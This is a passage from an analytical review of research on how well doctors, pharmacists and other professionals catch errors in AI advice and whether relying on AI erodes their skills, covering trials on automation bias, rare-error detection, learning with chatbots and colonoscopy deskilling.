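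In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice when told it comes from an AI rather than a human expert. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some doctors were told that it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy about equally under either label, even though the radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice.

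So the reply is probably right about the psychology. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* may be an exception. In this experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, an AI's suggested doses significantly changed what the doctors prescribed, while information about other doctors' doses did not. But seeing what other doctors prescribed differs from getting one doctor's advice, so this is a less direct test than Gaube and colleagues' comparison of labels.

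For the hospital, the source of the advice matters less than how often it comes and when. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves. An AI system can give advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) describes a simulation in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half, and the rest served as a no-advice comparison. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it.

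Most of the apparent deference was therefore agreement that would have happened anyway, presumably because the same cases mislead doctors and AI. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. Overall, the AI helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors had no reference materials, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

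### Explanations and warning lights

Reviewers might notice when an AI's reason for an answer is bad if they could see that reason. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions.

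A standard AI model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce that loss, although the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

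On these figures, clinicians would still gain on average from an AI that gave biased output for fewer than about 28% of patients and worked normally for the rest, though the patients it was biased against would be worse off. A hospital also can't find out whether explanations help just by asking its staff. Among the 86 intensive-care doctors, how useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

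A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One randomly assigned group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

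The researchers call this a nudge, but it also gave the physicians new information. The rating was an average from three AI models made by different developers, so it was in effect a second opinion on every case. The trial can't separate the benefit of the reminder to be careful from the benefit of knowing where to look. If all three models missed the same error, the wrong recommendation would get a green light, and physicians might trust it more than they would without a light.

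### Better AI and less careful people

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents an economic model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, even when a person checks its output. The person makes an effort only when the AI's signal leaves enough uncertainty to justify it. A more precise AI leaves less uncertainty, so the person more often accepts its answer without thinking.

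Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so each had a right answer. Recruiters got no AI, an AI that was right 75% or 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and they knew which they had. They practised on 12 applications, and the main analysis used the other 32.

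Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI and followed its advice less often. They also scored higher on a measure that combined their decisions with how confident they were. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage.

The evidence for a drop in accuracy is weaker than the title suggests. The difference between the two groups in how often they decided correctly was not statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one. Collins also notes that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and the other that it had performed "well", so the wording may have affected how hard people worked.

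The better AI probably made recruiters less attentive, but it is much less certain that it made their decisions worse. Its recommendations would have been right 85% of the time if nobody had changed them, and the recruiters brought this down to 74%.

They must have overruled many correct recommendations. If they caught half of the AI's errors, that would leave 7.5 wrong decisions in every 100. They made about 25.6, so the other 18 or so must have come from overruling correct recommendations. Even if they caught no errors, they must have overruled about 11 correct recommendations in every 100.

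The formula for residual error in the medication example leaves this out. If *f* is the share of correct drafts that a reviewer makes wrong, the full residual error is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With a 2% error rate and an 80% catch rate, 0.4% of sheets are still wrong after checking. If the pharmacist also introduces an error into one correct sheet in 200, the total is 0.89%. If she does this to more than about 1.6% of correct sheets, checking creates more errors than it removes. A pharmacist comparing doses with a patient's record is probably much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than a recruiter guessing at mathematical ability from a CV, but the hospital should count both missed errors and new ones.

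Recruiters are not the only people who perform worse than the AI they use. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, especially on tasks that involved making decisions.

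This doesn't mean that AI made people worse, because a person can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez describes, physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, quoted by Medical Economics, states more generally that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.

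Collins concludes that recruiters should not be involved in simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems reasonable when mistakes are about equally bad and someone can measure the AI's accuracy. It is less convincing for medication sheets, where some errors are much worse than others. A pharmacist who introduces a few trivial mistakes and stops one fatal dose lowers the AI's measured accuracy, but most patients would want her to keep checking.

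### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A person who reviews mostly accurate AI output is looking for rare errors. Psychologists have long studied similar searches, for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, and have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One reason is that people who rarely find a target become less willing to report one and quicker to decide that there isn't one. Another, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, is that they look at fewer of the objects in each image.

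Experts can also miss problems they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a radiologist miss rate of up to 30%.

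If checking AI output works the same way, the catch rate will fall as the AI improves. Whether more errors then reach patients depends on which falls faster. These are some possibilities for the hospital, ignoring any correct sheets that the pharmacist spoils:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0.40% |
| 1% | 70% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.45% |
| 0.3% | 0% | 0.30% |

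Residual error falls as long as the AI's error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the pharmacist's miss rate grows. If the AI's error rate halves, she can go from missing 20% of errors to missing almost 40% and patients will still receive fewer wrong sheets. Once the AI's error rate is below 0.4%, patients receive fewer wrong sheets than before even if she catches none of the errors. The danger is therefore greatest when the AI improves only slightly but people check its output much less carefully.

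In Wolfe's data, targets became 50 times rarer and the share that people missed rose about fourfold, but missed targets still fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, a much better AI will usually mean fewer uncorrected errors.

More fatal errors can reach patients even if the total number of errors falls. Suppose 0.1% of sheets contain a fatal error and the improved AI eliminates only harmless errors. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 55%, the share of patients who receive a fatal error rises from 0.02% to 0.045%.

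It is uncertain how well any of this applies to documents. Most of the research is about finding objects in images. A pharmacist who compares every dose with the patient's record is working more systematically than someone scanning a picture for anything odd. If she only skims each sheet for something that looks wrong, her task is probably closer to the luggage screener's.

### Ways to catch more

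One proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the eye-tracking study, readers without AI found 71% of the cancers that the AI later failed to flag. A reader who had already marked one of those cancers would miss it only if she changed her mind, which is probably less likely than never noticing it. Sánchez recommends that doctors list possible diagnoses before they consult an AI, but says that nobody has evaluated how this affects their diagnoses. Making a judgement first takes extra time, so the hospital might require it only for dangerous drugs.

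Another proposal is to add a second reader. If two pharmacists each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss only 16%. But they may find the same errors difficult. Suppose both always catch the easy half of the errors, and each independently misses 80% of the hard half. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 32%. If both see the same persuasive AI draft, or the second knows that the first has approved it, their mistakes will probably overlap even more. So the second pharmacist should work without seeing the first one's verdict, and ideally without seeing the draft.

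Adding a second person does not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn".

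The hospital could also plant errors. Airport security does this by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, both to keep screeners alert and to measure how many threats they catch. Planting errors may not improve alertness more than other methods do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases didn't make breast screening any more sensitive than having two people screen.

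The case for planting errors as a measurement is much stronger. A hospital usually knows only how often its pharmacists change a draft. Sánchez explains why such override rates mislead. A pharmacist who almost never changes anything may be approving drafts unread, or the AI may be accurate. If the hospital plants errors, it knows how many there were to catch.

Suppose the hospital plants 100 wrong doses and the pharmacists catch 80. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 72% and 88%, well above the 46% needed to break even. Even 30 planted errors would probably be enough to distinguish 80% from 46%. If the hospital repeats the test every year, it can also see whether checking has declined.

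The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If every planted error is a wrong dose but half of the AI's real errors are missing warnings, the result is weak evidence of how often pharmacists catch missing warnings. Planted errors also have to be rare. If the hospital produces 100 sheets a day and the AI gets 2% wrong, planting one error a day raises the error rate only from about 2% to 3%. If the AI gets just 0.2% wrong, planting one a day makes errors about six times as common, and pharmacists may catch more of them than they would in normal work. Planting one a week avoids most of this problem, but planting 100 then takes almost two years. Someone must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

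### From six cases to a working day

A physician who spends 75 minutes on six cases has more than 12 minutes for each. The physicians in the trials also knew that researchers were studying them, and no patient would suffer if they were wrong. In daily work they would have less time and more interruptions, but they could examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague. Some of these differences make errors easier to catch in the trials and others make them harder, so it is hard to tell whether the experiments overstate or understate how well physicians check AI output.

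The frequency of errors also matters. The trials planted errors in half of the cases, and the mammogram experiment planted them in 12 of 40. People who review a good AI's work may see hundreds of correct outputs between serious errors, which gives them more reason to relax. An hour-long experiment can't show how a year of this affects them, whether they learn the AI's weaknesses with practice, or how well they would later do without the AI.

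People in experiments can also have different beliefs about the system than people who use one at work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments on how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. It acknowledges that participants were not told whether the system had been validated. They may have assumed that it had been and that it made no errors. A pharmacist who has seen the AI make mistakes might be more suspicious.

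Evidence from actual care suggests that many AI errors get past people, but that the consequences are hard to predict. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 clinics in Kenya in which reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. In 67 of the 115, the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Clinicians left it out of the other 42%, but may sometimes have done so for reasons other than noticing the error. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

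AI can also help people overall even if they miss more of its errors. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists, with no increase in the false-alarm rate. Radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI didn't flag them, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did. If so, the additional cancers they found with its help outnumbered the ones they missed because of it.

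## Experiments on skill after AI help is removed

The hospital needs to know what its pharmacists can do when the drafting system is down, and whether its trainees are learning enough to check the system's work later. Several research teams have studied similar questions by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, then taking the AI away and testing everyone alone. Because assignment is random, a clear difference in test scores is probably an effect of having had the AI.

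A lower score after the AI has gone can still mean different things. The people who used it may have learned less from the practice than the others did. They may have lost skill that they had before. Or they may be just as capable but make less effort, having got used to help. A single test measures only the total:

gap in scores = learning missed + skill lost + effort withheld.

The hospital would respond differently to each. A pharmacist who does poor work on the first morning of an outage because she is out of the habit may be back to normal by the afternoon. A deskilled pharmacist needs practice before she can safely write sheets alone, and a never-skilled trainee has to learn the doses.

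### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these trials, with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple sums to three-step calculations. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

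The second trial repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is unreliable because of how the researchers excluded participants. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't add fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, including those who failed a simple attention check.

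This flaw could account for the whole gap. If both groups started with the same share of people who were bad at fractions, about 24% of those left in the AI group would have failed the rule without AI. If these people solved none of the test problems and everyone else in the group did as well as the controls, the AI group would average 56%, almost exactly what it scored, even if the AI had done no harm. That is a worst case, but it means the first trial can't show much by itself.

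Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and fixed it in the second trial. Participants first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved none. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost an aid. The gap shrank to 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. An effect of a few points after ten or fifteen minutes is still interesting, but it is much smaller than the first trial suggested.

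After the second trial, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Someone who is in a hurry or dislikes fractions is probably more likely both to ask for the answer and to do badly later.

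The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI, and the chat logs mostly confirm it. They solved 89% of the test problems, against 77% for controls who had no access to AI. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so the gap probably arose because the people who chose to ignore it were better at fractions or more willing to work. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but a test that short and easy can't rule out differences in patience or in ability on harder problems.

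To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives only hints or to one that gives answers.

### Did people know less or try less?

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. On fraction problems, extra skips account for about half of the gap in problems solved, and extra wrong answers account for the rest. The cause of either is unclear, because a person who has practised less may skip a problem that looks harder, and a person who has stopped caring may answer carelessly.

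A comment under Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) argues that participants had little reason to try, because their pay didn't depend on their performance and they suddenly had to think for themselves after a dozen problems with AI. The commenter wouldn't have felt motivated either. Flat pay can't be the whole explanation, since the controls had it too, but it may have made people who were used to quick answers more likely to give up. If so, the effect might disappear in a pharmacy, where a wrong dose has consequences.

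Lost skill is the least plausible explanation. Most adults who can do fractions learned them years ago and are unlikely to forget them in ten minutes. The gap probably reflects a mix of less practice and less effort. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't say whether the gap would last until the next day.

### Learning a programming library

Teaching people something entirely new is a cleaner way to study learning, because they have no skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

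According to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also calls this a 17% difference, though its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

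The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is probably the most important skill to learn for anyone who will later have to check AI-written code.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
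|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix bugs again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

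The developers who asked the AI about concepts learned roughly as much as those without AI and took slightly less time. But these groups are tiny, and they reflect how developers chose to use the AI. The four who kept asking it to fix bugs may have done so, and scored worst, because they were confused from the start. Only the overall comparison between developers with and without AI is based on random assignment.

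The instructions may also have encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat $150. Developers often face deadlines at work too, but these conditions differ from a setting in which learning is the goal.

In an early pilot, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In online trials without such checks, some of the control group may be secretly using AI.

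### Open chatbots and guided tutors

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomised both access to an AI tool and its design. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version instructed to protect their learning, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

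Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. On the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI, though the trial can't rule out a small loss. Bastani and colleagues say only that the tutor's safeguards "largely mitigated" the harm.

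The guided tutor more than doubled practice grades but didn't clearly improve exam grades. This fits Gan and Gan's warning that people's results with a tool don't show whether they are learning, so the hospital shouldn't judge trainees by the sheets they produce with AI.

This trial is better evidence about hints than the survey in the fractions trial, because the researchers assigned the tools. But it doesn't show that the hints caused the difference, since the guided tutor also had information from teachers about the problems.

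Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Stefanos Poulidis later studied a longer period of practice. They recruited 216 chess club members with at least a year of training for a 12-week programme on an app that played against them at their own level. At critical moments, the app alerted players that a very good move existed, let them look for it, and then showed whether they had found it. Half of the players could also press a button at any time to reveal the best move.

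In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that chess players without a button for AI help improved by 64%, while those with it improved by 30%. Players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. They knew that this was bad for their chess. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one said that it "won't win me games against humans later on". The gap between the groups remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

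Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, this would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, so playing less would explain somewhat under half of the difference. The rest presumably came from learning less per game. Players who had spent more time on chess before the study lost less by having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones.

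The experiment compares two ways of giving AI help, rather than AI help with none. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, confirms that both groups received the automatic alerts. Glessmer reports that the researchers also compared the players with people outside the programme, and that both groups in the programme had improved more. The researchers did not assign those outsiders at random, so the outsiders may have been less keen. Still, even the players with the button got better at chess over the 12 weeks, though less than they could have.

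*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found weak evidence of a similar pattern with logic puzzles. The researchers varied how much it cost participants to ask the AI for help, which changed how often they asked. Everyone improved, but the group with cheap help improved about a third less than the group with no help, a difference that could well be due to chance. The method is still useful because changing the price gives researchers some control over how much people rely on AI without dictating how they use it.

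### When people learn more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a benefit from AI access rather than harm. In the trial, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI.

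The test right after the session had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. But the experiment was supervised in person and its benefits lasted a week, so it deserves at least as much weight as trials that tested people online a minute after the AI was removed.

The results may be opposite because people used the AI differently. Liu and colleagues' participants mostly asked for answers. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of their AI users as working with the AI, mainly by having it explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work. Their students knew that they had to learn the topic and that better performance would pay more. Those with AI spent as long on the assignment as those without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's developers, however, were told to hurry. If AI lets people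 finish early, they may lose the practice that the extra time would have given them.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it properly. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them lost their advantage by the following week, while those who used it as a tutor kept theirs, but these students, too, had chosen how to use it. In a review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) notes that several trials randomised which tool people got, but none randomised how much of the thinking people did for themselves. The evidence is therefore consistent with the popular conclusion that AI is harmless as long as people stay mentally engaged, but doesn't establish it.

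AI explanations can help when people have no other help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a mathematics experiment with 274 people, those who saw ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who saw no hints. The gains from human tutors' hints did not differ significantly from the gains from ChatGPT's. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while the AI assessed their attempts and gave advice. They improved by almost one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for training. The AI did not do the task for them, so they got all of the practice.

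Evidence from real jobs is also encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who had an AI assistant that suggested replies, which helped the less experienced agents most. When technical failures made the assistant unavailable, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. Contractor and Reyes describe this as consistent with learning. The agents also gained ordinary experience over those months, so this evidence is weaker than a random withdrawal of the AI would provide. But the study covered months of normal work, whereas most of the experiments lasted less than an hour.

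Contractor and Reyes mention two other recent studies. In one, adults with less education kept part of their improvement when they did a follow-up task without AI. In the other, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that result holds up, it counts against using AI drafts to train beginners. The reason may be that senior lawyers recognise good arguments in a draft and remember them, while junior lawyers can't tell which parts are good.

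The results of a trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group fall between the good and bad results of other experiments. The consultants had no technical background and used AI for data-science tasks that were new to them. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants could do more with it but, as Shen and Tamkin report, did not keep the ability when they lost access. Their performance dropped without AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean they lost skill, since someone who can't write data-analysis code after the trial may not have been able to write it before.

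### What the experiments can identify

Most of these trials provide a good estimate of how a particular kind of AI access affects performance on a particular test, but separating the causes of that total effect requires more evidence.

The evidence that people can learn less when they use AI is good. Shen and Tamkin's developers started without knowledge of the library, so the AI group's lower scores can't be due to forgotten skill. That group may have tried less hard on the quiz, but this seems unlikely to explain why the gap was largest on debugging. The school trial also suggests that people learn less, although its students may already have had some relevant skill. In the chess experiment, both groups improved, but one improved less. Fan describes another trial, with 120 people, in which those who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days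 later. Any reluctance to try without AI would probably have passed by then.

Lower effort is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues found more skipping in two of their three trials, which suggests it. Researchers could measure effort better by paying half of the participants for each right answer. If the gap closed among the paid participants, lower effort had caused most of it. Researchers could also give everyone twenty more problems without AI, because people who had only got out of the habit should catch up quickly.

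None of the experiments shows that people lost skill they already had. To show that, researchers would need to test people who could already do the task well, before and after they used AI, and find that their scores fell more than those of a comparison group. The fractions trial included a short test beforehand, but it had only easy one-step problems and the final test included harder ones, so a lower score on the final test does not prove that anyone got worse.

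The trials also can't show that AI differs from other easy sources of answers. Students who copy from the back of the textbook probably learn less too. Anthropic lists the comparison with human help as an open question. This limitation matters little to a hospital deciding whether trainees should use the system, because trainees couldn't get several hundred completed medication sheets from a textbook.

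### From beginners to experts

These results don't show that AI will gradually make experienced professionals incompetent. The fractions trial found a 6-point loss after about ten minutes with the AI, but the loss can't keep growing at that rate. If it did, people would be unable to solve any of the problems after little more than two hours.

Missing practice also affects beginners and experts differently. A beginner learns a lot in an hour of practice, so she misses a lot if the AI does the work for that hour. A pharmacist with twenty years' experience learns little from writing one more sheet, but going without practice for months or years might harm her skills. No trial that ends after 35 minutes, or even 12 weeks, can measure that. She may also get enough practice elsewhere to slow any decline, for instance by answering doctors' questions about doses.

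The experiments could also understate the problem. The chess players asked for more help as the weeks passed, so a short trial may understate how much people come to rely on AI. Experts might lose skills they rarely use, such as working out a dose for an unusual patient, long before common ones, and a test of ordinary cases wouldn't reveal the loss.

The experiments therefore give the hospital more reason to worry about its trainees than about its experienced pharmacists. A sensible precaution would be to have trainees write a sheet themselves before seeing the AI's draft, and to test them regularly without the AI.

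The hospital could test all its experienced staff without AI, then randomly assign half to write sheets by hand one day a week for a year. It would pay everyone a bonus for accuracy on a second test, and let those who did badly practise for a few days before a third. If those who only reviewed drafts declined relative to the others, that would show they had lost skill, and the third test would show how quickly they could regain it. Until somebody runs a trial like this, the closest evidence comes from observing professionals such as endoscopists and pilots after automation has become routine.

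## Field studies of professionals after AI becomes routine

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying skill loss because doctors can do the same examination with or without AI. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's colon, looks for growths called polyps, and removes any that could become cancerous. The AI marks anything in the live video that looks like a polyp.

The usual measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. But the rate measures skill only indirectly. A colonoscopy counts the same whether the doctor finds one of four adenomas or all four. The rate also depends on the patients. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a clinic's rate can fall simply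 because it starts seeing younger patients.

### A fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the AI was in place, the equipment switched it on or off by date as part of a trial, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

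The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower afterwards (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. If that is the reason, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction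 to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*).

### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Osmani pointed out that a heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. But they may not have been much busier, since some of the extra diagnostic work presumably replaced screening.

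A change in the patients seems a more serious possibility. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, although they only divided age into under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason.

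When they used AI in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also lower both rates, since the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

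Data from the later period alone would suggest that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, by comparing it with doctors who had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

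Zhou also criticizes the lack of data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the colon while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry this stage find fewer adenomas, and they might hurry because they have come to rely on AI or because more patients are waiting.

In the study's secondary results, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says the lack of a significant fall in secondary outcomes is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the detection rate fell by about the same proportion, so this result hardly contradicts the main one. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, did not fall. That is more reassuring, but they are so rare that a fall of almost half would have been within the margin of error.

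Most of the drop came from the five women in the study, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would be expected if they had just had an unusually good three months. The statistical model allowed doctors to have different usual rates but apparently not to respond differently to AI, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval.

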